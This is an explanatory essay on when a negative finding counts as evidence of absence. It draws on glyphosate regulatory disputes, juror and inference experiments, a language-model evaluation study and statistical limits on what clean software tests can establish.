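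The table may also record the judgements of Monsanto, the maker of the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, rather than BfR's. BfR copied much of its text from documents Monsanto had submitted. For studies published after 2000, it copied Monsanto's evaluations word for word and added no comments of its own. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues assume that BfR agreed with those evaluations. If BfR did not check them, the problem was more that its scientists failed to do their own review than that they applied a double standard.

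### How the agencies defend their methods

Regulators prefer guideline studies because standard methods make results easier to compare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the guidelines. Companies must also follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules that regulators introduced after fraud in industry testing came to light. The rules make it easier to trace what a laboratory did. Many reviewers also score studies for reliability on a scale that employees of the chemical company BASF published in 1997, and studies that follow the guidelines and rules score much higher on it. These are sensible protections against fraud and carelessness, but a laboratory can follow them all and still run a test that has little chance of detecting a hazard.

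The agencies then combine the studies in what they call a weight-of-evidence assessment. EFSA (2015) describes this as checking where all the available information agrees or conflicts and weighing results by their reliability and relevance. EPA takes a similar approach. Its pesticide office gave most weight to tests of pure glyphosate and to doses people might realistically encounter.

Staff from EFSA and BfR defended the European assessment in more detail in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017). For genotoxicity, they put most weight on experiments in live mammals. Only two of these were positive, and in both the researchers had injected mice with roughly the dose that kills half of them, so the damage could have been a side effect of poisoning. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to guidelines because it explains why a flaw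 would produce a false positive.

The argument about tumours is more mixed. In one experiment, 4 of the 50 male mice on the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, compared with none of the 150 mice in the control group and the two lower-dose groups. The strength of this evidence depends on which mice are compared.

- Highest dose against the control group: if glyphosate had no effect, all four tumours would occur in the high-dose group 5.9% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% cutoff.
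- Highest dose against all the others: the same thing would happen only 0.36% of the time.

Tarazona and colleagues treated the lack of significance in the first comparison as evidence against the result, although that comparison leaves out half the mice. Under the OECD's guidance, significance in either a direct comparison or a trend across doses is enough to reject chance as the explanation, though a significant result may still be biologically unimportant.

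The argument from the other experiments is more convincing. In one, mice received nearly five times as much glyphosate, and none of the 49 males examined had this cancer. The EU assessment also drew on 12 valid studies in mice and rats. If each study checked 20 kinds of tumour in each sex, there would be 480 comparisons, and one or two results with a probability of 0.36% or less could occur by chance.

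### Why the cancer agency disagreed

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It considered the evidence of cancer limited in people and sufficient in animals, and the evidence of genotoxicity strong.

IARC had seen different studies. It uses public evidence, partly because many regulators, according to the website GreenFacts, rely mainly on industry data that outsiders cannot see. The EU assessment included five valid animal studies that IARC did not consider. The difference was even larger for genotoxicity. In EPA's assessment, 94 of the 95 company-commissioned studies were negative, while 83 of the 118 peer-reviewed studies in IARC's were positive. An agency's conclusion could depend heavily on which group of studies it trusted.

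The agencies also assessed different things. IARC considered both glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it, whereas the EU assessed glyphosate alone and left the finished products to national authorities. EFSA says this mainly explains the disagreement, because other ingredients may cause the damage seen with some products. If so, both agencies could be right, but the EU's conclusion would not reassure someone who sprays the finished product.

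Another common explanation accounts for at most part of the disagreement: IARC asks whether something can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask how likely it is to do so at realistic doses. But the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), like IARC, assesses whether a substance is hazardous regardless of how much of it people encounter. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate*, ECHA concluded in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen or a cause of mutations.

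The agencies also differ in how they combine conflicting results. Stabroek News' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015) cites the toxicologist Peter Jenkinson as saying that IARC allows one positive study to outweigh a larger number of negative ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on the studies' sensitivity, so it is wrong either to always favour the positive study or to simply count studies. Suppose the studies err independently and have a false-positive rate of 5%. If their sensitivity is 80%, two negatives outweigh one positive. If their sensitivity is only 19%, as in the small drug trial described earlier, it takes nine.

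IARC's categories are also lopsided. Group 1 contains agents that cause cancer in humans, Group 2A those that probably do and Group 2B those that possibly do. Group 3 is for agents that IARC cannot classify. Group 4 was for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but IARC put only one chemical in it, caprolactam. IARC abolished the group in 2019 and moved caprolactam to Group 3. Of the 58 pesticides that Tarazona and colleagues found in IARC's lists, 34 were in Group 3 and none in Group 4. Because IARC has hardly ever declared anything safe, its failure to declare a pesticide safe is almost no evidence of danger.

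Tarazona and colleagues also compared the two systems' verdicts on 53 pesticides. The verdicts were equivalent for about half. The EU was stricter on 14 pesticides and IARC on 11, so European regulators are not always more lenient than IARC. However, eight of the 11 cases in which IARC was stricter came from its recent assessments.

### Uneven scrutiny and uneven standards

Van Zwanenberg and colleagues think regulators may sometimes require less evidence of harm than of safety. One good study of patients may justify restricting a drug because of a serious side effect, while showing that a drug has none usually takes several large trials. They accept this difference because regulators state it openly and give reasons for it. In the terms of the previous section, it is a low decision threshold.

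They would also accept that a standard which favours safety can be scientifically valid, even though they oppose it as a policy. Scientists would first have to judge the reliability of each study in the same way, then say openly how much evidence they require before calling a product unsafe. They consider it bad science to check only unwelcome studies for errors, because this gives the user of the assessment a false picture of the evidence.

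When a reviewer discards nearly all positive findings, the absence of reliable evidence of harm is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose ten independent studies each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and a reviewer discards 98% of positive findings whether they are right or wrong. The chance that no positive finding survives is 85% if the product is harmful and 99% if it is harmless. "No reliable evidence of harm in ten studies" therefore divides the odds of harm by less than 1.2, which is much less reassuring than it sounds. A reviewer who discarded mostly false positives would weaken the evidence much less, but readers cannot tell from the number of discarded studies whether the reviewer did so.

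The two practices can be hard to separate. At a meeting of Britain's Committee on Toxicity in 2006, one member said the committee had "a particular responsibility to seek and to avoid false positives", and the minutes record no objection. This is a policy about which mistakes to avoid, and reasonable people can disagree about it. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues suspect that officials who hold such a policy are reluctant to admit it, so they call inconclusive evidence of harm "unreliable". They also suggest that overworked officials copy companies' assessments and that agencies avoid admitting past mistakes. They present these as hypotheses and concede that there is little evidence about officials' motives.

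### A reassuring review and its retraction

In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review that had concluded Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The journal's editor cited "serious ethical concerns", according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). The campaign group U.S. Right to Know quotes his finding that the review based its conclusions solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term research. He was also concerned that Monsanto employees had written parts of the review without credit, and that its named authors may have received undisclosed payments.

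In 2017, court documents revealed Monsanto's role in the review, but Sasha Kaurov says that nobody asked for a retraction until he and the historian Naomi Oreskes did in July 2025. Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* includes comments from Kaurov and from the toxicologist Ian Shaw, who notes that 1,311 scientific papers had cited the review. New Zealand's health service was still citing it in 2024 as evidence that glyphosate has low acute toxicity.

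Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review properly acknowledged the company's involvement. According to Hagstrom's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate*, Health Canada says its conclusions still stand because it had evaluated the main underlying data independently. In July 2026 a large group of toxicologists, several of whom work for chemical companies or consultancies, demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that nobody has shown fraud or a scientific flaw, that the review disclosed its limited access to data, and that later reviewers with fuller access reached similar conclusions.

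They are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. A review produces no new data, so regulators who had already examined the underlying studies have little reason to change their minds. But anyone who treated the review as independent confirmation of Monsanto's studies was counting the same evidence twice. The long delay also suggests that reassuring papers can escape scrutiny, though journals and other scientists were as responsible as regulators.

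### How far four cases can go

Van Zwanenberg and colleagues chose their cases partly because they already knew them, and two drew on their own earlier research. They openly favour more precautionary risk assessment. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but they acknowledge that the cases do not represent all regulation. In each case, regulators had judged a product acceptable despite studies that suggested harm, so the sample will contain many examples of regulators discounting such studies. To find out how common the practice is, researchers would need to select assessments at random, including ones that led to bans.

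The critics' own material includes a counterexample to the claim that regulators accept evidence of safety too easily. US regulators had rejected the ten-rat study as unreliable, and while British advisers were defending the fungicides, the US regulators reportedly intended to cancel most uses on food crops.

*What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) describes another case in which EPA was stricter than the laboratory that ran the test. In 2001 a company sponsored a study of a glyphosate salt in pregnant rats. At the two highest doses, the rats' two-week-old pups moved 45–72% less than normal. The laboratory dismissed this as incidental, but in 2005 EPA accepted it as a harmful effect and lowered the dose it considered harmless.

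European authorities apparently never received the study, although companies were selling products containing the salt in the EU at the time. Even a fair review cannot take account of a study that the reviewers never see. Since 2021, companies and laboratories have had to notify EFSA when they commission or carry out a study to support an application, so that officials can check whether any are missing.

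The EU has approved glyphosate until December 2033, after a new assessment led by four countries instead of Germany. In June 2025 the European Commission asked EFSA and ECHA to evaluate new cancer findings from the Ramazzini Institute. If the agencies publish their reasons for accepting or discounting the study, outsiders can check whether they held the company studies to the same standard.

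## Do people adjust to how good the test was?

People who discount a negative finding may be neglecting absence, or they may be allowing for hazards the test would miss. If they are allowing for misses, they should give a negative finding more weight as the test becomes more sensitive, whereas if they are neglecting absence, the test's sensitivity should make little difference.

### No residue on the suspect

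*Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* (Thompson, Scurich and colleagues, 2017) compared the two predictions in mock trials. The defendant had allegedly fired a gun, but investigators looked for gunshot residue on the defendant and found none. The first experiment used 115 undergraduates. The chance of detecting residue on someone who had fired was 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the group. The second experiment added rates of 60% and 90%.

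If people who have not fired a gun never carry residue, the likelihood ratio for finding none equals the chance of missing it on a shooter. The table shows how a negative finding should change the belief of a juror who was 80% sure of guilt beforehand.

| Chance of detecting residue on a shooter | Finding none multiplies the odds of guilt by | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80% |
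| 50% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 62% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 29% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The odds should halve at 50% even if innocent people sometimes pick up residue elsewhere. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019) explain why with a DNA case in *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of…’*. Mr Smith is accused of attacking Ms Johnson, who spat on her attacker's T-shirt, and the laboratory finds only Smith's own DNA on his T-shirt. If he attacked her, her DNA must have failed to transfer or the laboratory must have missed it, and the shirt must have picked up no DNA from anyone else. If he did not attack her, the shirt need only have picked up no DNA from anyone else. The probability of that appears in both halves of the likelihood ratio and cancels, which leaves the probability that her DNA failed to transfer or the laboratory missed it.

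The students were less likely to convict, and rated the case as weaker, when detection was certain than when it was impossible. But neither their verdicts nor their ratings differed significantly between a 50% chance of detection and no chance. Temple Law School quotes the researchers' conclusion that jurors gave the negative finding "little or no weight" at 50%.

The verdicts alone would be weak support for that conclusion. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 38 students, and a drop in convictions from 60% to 40% would have been statistically significant only about four times in ten. Halving the odds should also change few verdicts. If jurors convict when they are at least 91% sure, only those who started between 91% and 95% would change their verdict. The ratings are better evidence, because a juror can rate a case as weaker and still vote to convict.

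For the second experiment, Thompson and colleagues recruited 420 people called for jury service. These jurors were more likely to convict when the chance of detection was 0% or 50% than when it was 100%, but verdicts did not differ between the 50%, 60% and 90% groups. Rates of 50% and 60% should have nearly the same effect, so similar verdicts are expected there. Comparing 60% with 90% is a better test, because a negative finding should divide the odds by 2.5 at 60% and by 10 at 90%. With about 84 jurors in each group, the experiment had roughly a three in four chance of detecting a drop in convictions from 60% to 40%, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

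Thompson and colleagues suggest that jurors use a crude scale, giving no weight to a test that cannot detect anything, a great deal to one that always does, and moderate weight to everything in between. Or jurors may have doubted the stated rates. A shooter might have washed his hands, for example, making detection less likely than the expert said. If half of all shooters washed off all the residue, a rate of 60% would fall to 30% and one of 90% to 45%. A negative test should then lower the odds by a factor of 1.4 or 1.8, a difference that would be hard to detect in verdicts. But a rate of 100% would also fall, to 50%, so this doesn't explain why jurors clearly treated that rate as special.

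Prosecutors sometimes call experts to explain why a forensic test found nothing, because they worry that television has taught jurors to expect forensic evidence in every case. Some of the students in the residue experiment therefore read testimony that a negative finding was inconclusive, while others read testimony that stressed its value for judging what probably happened. Neither kind of testimony made a significant difference. In the trial about drugging and assault described earlier, however, an expert's caution had removed the effect of a negative test. The students in the residue experiment already had a figure for the chance of detection, so the expert may have had little to add.

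Real jurors often don't get such a figure. Thompson and Scurich (2018) note in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* that people often dismiss negative forensic findings by saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". ISHI News' *The Power of No DNA* describes a conference talk arguing that experts should evaluate and report a failure to find DNA as carefully as a match. Even a juror who reasons well cannot adjust to the quality of the search after hearing only that the laboratory found nothing.

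### Explaining a negative finding

Mock jurors also seem to ignore a witness who says that the defendant is not the culprit. *Jurors' Perceptions of the Probative Value of Non-Identifications*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, reports three experiments on this. In the first, 163 people read about a case. Those who read that a witness had ruled out the defendant were no more likely to acquit than those whose case had no witness.

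In the second, 220 people read that the witness had ruled out the defendant, but the witness's reasons varied. When the witness explained that the culprit had blond hair and everybody in the line-up had brown hair, the conviction rate was half that in the other groups. Merely insisting that he knew what he had seen did not lower the rate.

Both explanations can account for this. The blond hair shows that the witness had a good enough view to notice it, which suggests he would have recognised the culprit. It also gives jurors something present to picture, instead of only a failure to match. A statement like "I stood a metre away in daylight" would separate the two explanations better, because it would make the witness more reliable without describing a different culprit.

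The jurors' reasoning in the third experiment, which had 642 participants, is harder to defend. An expert told them how much weight a witness's answer deserved, but they gave a failure to identify the defendant more weight when the other evidence against him was weak, and an identification more weight when that evidence was strong. The other evidence should affect how sure a juror is at the end, but not how far the witness's answer shifts the odds.

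Jurors can also be insensitive to the quality of positive findings. *NASW's Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from an American association of science writers, describes mock jurors who found likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating. This is partly reasonable, because if guilt and innocence start out equally likely, a ratio of 450 already makes guilt 99.8% probable. But Line, Jaramillo and colleagues also found, in *Prior beliefs about the evidentiary weight of crime scene data*, that people had trouble telling good evidence from bad and gave similar weight to even flimsy kinds. Information about errors can help. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that jurors thought fingerprint evidence less reliable after learning its error rates.

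If people also treat strong and weak positive findings alike, their crude response to gunshot residue evidence may have little to do with absence. They may find it hard to work out how much an error rate should change their beliefs.

### Noticing how a sample was chosen

People do better when they can see for themselves why something might be missing. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng, Griffiths and Chater, 2017) examines how people who have never seen an event decide whether it is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. A Bayesian model predicts that they will lean further towards "impossible" the more often the event would be expected if it were possible. For example, if a machine that can produce a red light would do so on 30% of its runs, ten runs without one reduce the odds that it can by a factor of about 35. If it would do so on only 5% of runs, the same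 ten runs reduce the odds by a factor of 1.7. In two experiments, people's judgements were consistent with a simple model of this kind.

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people notice that a method of collecting evidence has excluded some of it. Their model gives each possible observation a value of 1 if the method would let the learner see it and 0 if it would hide it. Failing to see something is evidence only if the method would have let the learner see it.

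In the first experiment, 100 undergraduates imagined that they were studying animals on an island. They all saw 20 small birds with an invented property, "plaxium blood", and then estimated how many animals of other kinds had it. The researchers told half the students that the expedition had collected only small birds, and the other half that it had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The second method could have turned up an owl or a lizard with plaxium, so the lack of one suggests that the property is confined to small birds. The first method would have excluded those animals even if they had plaxium, so their absence is not evidence that they lack it.

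The students generalised less widely under the second method, as the model predicted. The data were about 14 times as probable if the method mattered as if it didn't. Some students in each half also saw five other animals, all without plaxium. The model predicted that this evidence would matter most to students who had been told that the expedition collected only small birds, because the others already had reason to doubt that the property was widespread, and it did.

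In the second experiment, a robot collected rocks on an imaginary planet. For some of the 225 online participants, the robot had a claw that could pick up only small rocks. For the others, it had a camera that detected plaxium in rocks of any size. Everyone saw the same small rocks, all containing plaxium. The absence of large rocks could easily be chance after two rocks but not after twelve, so the model predicted that the difference between claw and camera would grow with the sample. There was no clear difference after two rocks, but there was very strong evidence of a difference after six and after twelve.

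A third experiment, with 789 participants, also varied how common large rocks were on the planet. Participants saw a picture in which large rocks outnumbered small ones by six to one, or the reverse. Suppose the picture is accurate and the camera picks at random from the rocks that contain plaxium. If every rock contains it, the chance of getting nine small ones in a row is about 1 in 40 million when large rocks are common, but 1 in 4 when they are rare. The absence of large rocks from the camera's sample should therefore matter far more when large rocks are common. How common they are should make no difference when the claw collects the sample.

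People expected plaxium in large rocks less often when those rocks were common, but the predicted difference between claw and camera did not clearly appear. They seem to have noticed how common large rocks were without working out when it mattered. The Bayes factor for the predicted pattern was 0.53, which is inconclusive by the standard of 1/3 mentioned earlier, although three variations of the experiment gave much the same result. Taking this experiment together with a fourth, Hayes and colleagues nonetheless conclude that base rates change the effect of the sampling method.

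A claw that cannot lift large rocks is a test with zero sensitivity for them, and participants treated it as one. Jurors drew the same distinction between detection rates of 0% and 100%. The distinction was unusually hard to overlook in the rock experiments, because participants had to answer every question about the method correctly before they could begin, which most readers of a safety report don't have to do.

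### Common and rare observations

In *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022) measured more precisely how people weigh common observations against rare ones. They showed people 2, 5 or 10 balls from one of two jars and asked which jar the balls came from. In the harder version with unequal evidence, the rare colour made up 20% of the balls in one jar and 10% in the other. In the easier version, the figures were 40% and 10%.

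Drawing a common ball here amounts to observing the absence of a rare one. In the harder version, a rare ball doubles the odds that the sample came from the jar with more rare balls (0.2 ÷ 0.1), while a common ball multiplies those odds by 0.89 (0.8 ÷ 0.9). It therefore takes about six common balls to cancel a rare one. With one rare ball and nine common ones, the odds come to 2 × 0.89⁹, or about 0.7, which favours the jar with fewer rare balls. A person who ignored the common balls would choose the other jar.

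The researchers worked out which of several strategies best fitted each of 198 people's answers. Bayesian strategies, which give each colour a weight and add up the weights, fitted 55% of people best in the harder version and 86% in the easier one. Others followed simpler rules or guessed. Many of the people best fitted by a Bayesian strategy used the wrong weights, so they consistently erred in one direction. People with simpler rules were less biased in this way, but their choices were more erratic.

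These percentages suggest that most people can use common observations as evidence, at least when the evidence is fairly strong. But it is not always clear which strategy a person used. For each Bayesian strategy, the evidence that it fit best was strong for no more than 42% of the people assigned to it, perhaps because these strategies resemble one another. The sample was also selective, because people could take part only if they first got at least 80% right with two very different jars.

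### Language models as evaluators

People increasingly use language models to check records, for example to find out whether a drug's label warns of a certain condition. If the model finds no mention of the condition, it has to judge whether the label would have mentioned it. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested three models on this: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

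One of their questions is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The model gets a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" if the list is the official index for the whole conference, but "unknown" if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of only the main track. The main test had 2,500 such pairs of examples, and only the description of the search differed within each pair.

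| With no special instructions | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "no" although the search was incomplete | 37% | 41% | 76% |
| Said "unknown" although the search was complete | 22% | 12% | 1% |
| Got both members of a pair right | 43% | 48% | 23% |

A reader who sees only a model's "no" can use these rates to calculate how much that answer raises the odds that the search was complete (its likelihood ratio). Haiku answered "no" for 88% of complete searches and 41% of incomplete ones, so its "no" roughly doubles the odds. A "no" from Gemma multiplies them by only 1.3.

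The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was partial. No model identified more than 28% of such lists under any of the four kinds of instruction, and Gemma often identified none. When the type of source implied that the list was complete, the models were right at least 82% of the time.

Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped overall. Haiku then got both members right in 80% of pairs, and learning that it had answered "no" multiplied the odds that the search was complete by about 7. Other instructions mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing another. When the researchers told Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 13% of incomplete searches, but its wrong "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31% of complete ones.

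The problem also appeared with real conference proceedings. When Haiku had the rule and reasoned step by step, it was right on 98% of the lists that were complete but covered only one of the two collections, but on only 28% of the lists that contained some of the titles from both.

The scoring is stricter than probability theory because it allows only "no" and "unknown". If a keyword search for a phrase returns 20 titles that lack it, that is fairly good evidence that no title contains it, even though the search was incomplete, so "probably not" would be a reasonable answer. All three models are small, and larger ones may do better. Still, the models' usual mistake was to treat a partial search like a complete one, whereas the undergraduates neglected absence, treating a search with a 50% chance of success much like no search at all.

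### An experiment to separate the explanations

In the experiments with residue and rocks, people reacted strongly when a search was certain to succeed or certain to fail, which contradicts the claim that they ignore absence. The jurors' verdicts fit well with a narrower claim, that people underuse absence when it is informative but not conclusive. The view that people adjust rationally to a test's quality correctly predicts the direction in which their judgments change, but there is no good explanation under this view for why verdicts were similar at 60% and 90%. None of these experiments varied how harmful a mistake would be, so we cannot tell from them whether people believe reports of danger more readily because a miss would be worse than a false alarm.

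A better experiment would independently vary the test's sensitivity, the hazard's rarity and the harm caused by a miss. Its subjects should be people who evaluate tests for a living, such as toxicologists, food inspectors and those who test AI systems. Each would read files about invented products, estimate the probability of a hazard, and then decide whether to withdraw the product. If specificity is always 95%, a negative finding should have these effects.

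| Sensitivity | Odds multiplied by | If 10% of products are hazardous | If 50% are hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 5% |

Evaluators who adjust to the quality of the test should give estimates close to these. If they neglect absence, their estimates should fall too little as sensitivity rises. Their estimates should also fall less after "no toxin detected" than after "passed as clean", although both report the same result. The files should also include positive findings from the same tests. Evaluators who respond just as weakly to those have trouble with error rates in general.

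One argument is that people discount absences because absences are usually common. Researchers could test this by varying how common the hazard is, which the card experiments in Milan did only slightly. If evaluators discount absences for this reason, they will give a negative finding less weight when 10% of products are hazardous than when 50% are, even though the finding multiplies the odds of a hazard by the same factor in both cases.

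How bad a miss would be should affect an evaluator's decisions but not her estimates. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should withdraw any product with more than a 1% probability of being hazardous, which means every product in the table except the one at 0.6%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should withdraw none of them. If she also gives higher probabilities when a miss would be worse, she is counting the harm twice.

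Researchers should analyse each evaluator separately, as Eissa and colleagues did. If half of the evaluators ignored negative findings and the other half gave them the correct weight, the average would make it look as if everyone had given them moderate weight.

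## What a run of clean tests can establish

A negative finding from a weak test barely changes the odds of a hazard, but testers can repeat the test. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Statisticians reply that a long run of clean tests puts an upper limit on the program's plausible failure rate, which is often all its users need to know.

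Dijkstra allowed some exceptions in the same essay, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. For example, if a function has a finite set of possible inputs, a tester can try them all. This is seldom practical, so testers nearly always have to take a sample. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to get through them.

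### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent random sample of those uses. The probability that n tests in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would be quite surprising, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

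p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would be clean. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit. For example, a surgeon who has done an operation 30 times without a death can rule out, at that confidence level, only a death rate above about 10%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (1995), urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

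| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

The approximation gives a limit that is slightly too high for short runs. After ten clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne, 2022) suggests using 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is accurate to about 1%.

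The limit is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the tests, so it is a poor best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism builds up when people combine several such limits. Suppose a machine has ten parts and each has passed 300 tests. Adding the ten limits of 1% suggests that some part could fail in 10% of uses. But if the ten failure rates added up to 10%, the chance of 3,000 clean tests would be less than one in a trillion, and the correct limit for the sum is still 1%.

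### Betting on the next run

The rule of three does not give the probability that a product is good enough, because that also depends on the prior. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next m trials will be clean as

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, there is a 99% chance that the next ten will all be clean. The chance is about 50% for the next 1,000 and only 10% for the next 9,000. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is still quite plausible after 1,000 clean trials, and at that rate another 1,000 would all be clean only 37% of the time.

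The even bet depends on the prior. Treating all failure rates as equally likely, which sounds neutral, implies a 99% probability that the product fails more often than once in 100 uses. That is very pessimistic for most engineered products. The Jeffreys prior, another popular "neutral" choice, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and gives about a 71% chance that n clean trials will be followed by n more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that because such priors lead to conflicting conclusions, assessors should use what they know about the product. It also concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative", warning that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision.

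### Reliability that testing cannot reach

Some computer systems have to be so reliable that nobody could test them for long enough to confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the usual requirement for critical systems in airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, there is about a 10% chance that one such system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

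An assessor with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure to have even odds of another billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims such reliability after a feasible amount of testing must have believed in it almost as strongly beforehand.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Faster testing can help with slow systems. If a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test ten inputs a second, the wait with one copy drops to 1.3 years. But flight controls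 receive ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so faster testing would save little time.

Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive as a program improves. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the developers had tested the system for 22 times its expected running time before the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

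Engineers have tried to avoid the problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program, which vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But checking that the failures are independent would take far too much testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two failing together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate over 300 times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

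Self-driving cars need less extreme reliability, but still too much to prove with test drives. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to go 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that averaged 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Non-fatal injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

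Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate that driverless cars are safe enough before they go on sale. The cars may still be safe enough, but much of the evidence either way has to come from cars already in service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that waiting may also lead to more deaths if cars would improve faster on the road.

Regulators have dealt with unprovable reliability requirements in different ways. Aviation guidance from the 1980s and 1990s replaced failure probabilities for software with requirements for good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice falls far short of showing that the software meets the original requirement. They prefer to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. Under Britain's nuclear guidelines, for example, no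 one could assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to have separate safety systems.

### Adding what is known about the design

An assessor who has studied a program's design and its developers' record has reasons to trust it before any testing. Those reasons are hard to turn into a prior, because a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and nobody has evidence that detailed.

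Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few probabilities that the assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with them, and the method's result is the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives after the tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) provides a general solution for predicting future failures.

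In the simplest case, the assessor gives only the probability q that the program has no faults at all. If it does have faults, it may fail at any rate x. After n clean runs, the probability that the next m are clean is

[q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ⁿ]

The assessor must then find the x that makes this lowest. It lies between a high x, at which the tests would almost certainly have revealed the faults, and a very low x, at which the program will probably get through the next m runs anyway. For example, if q is 50% and both n and m are 1,000, the worst failure rate is about one in 1,100. The table shows the resulting confidence for any large n. The top row is for the assessor who thinks all failure rates equally likely.

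| Belief before testing | Next n runs clean | Next 10n runs clean |
|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 50% | 9% |
| 10% chance of no faults | at least 48% | at least 16% |
| 50% chance of no faults | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 90% chance of no faults | at least 97% | at least 93% |

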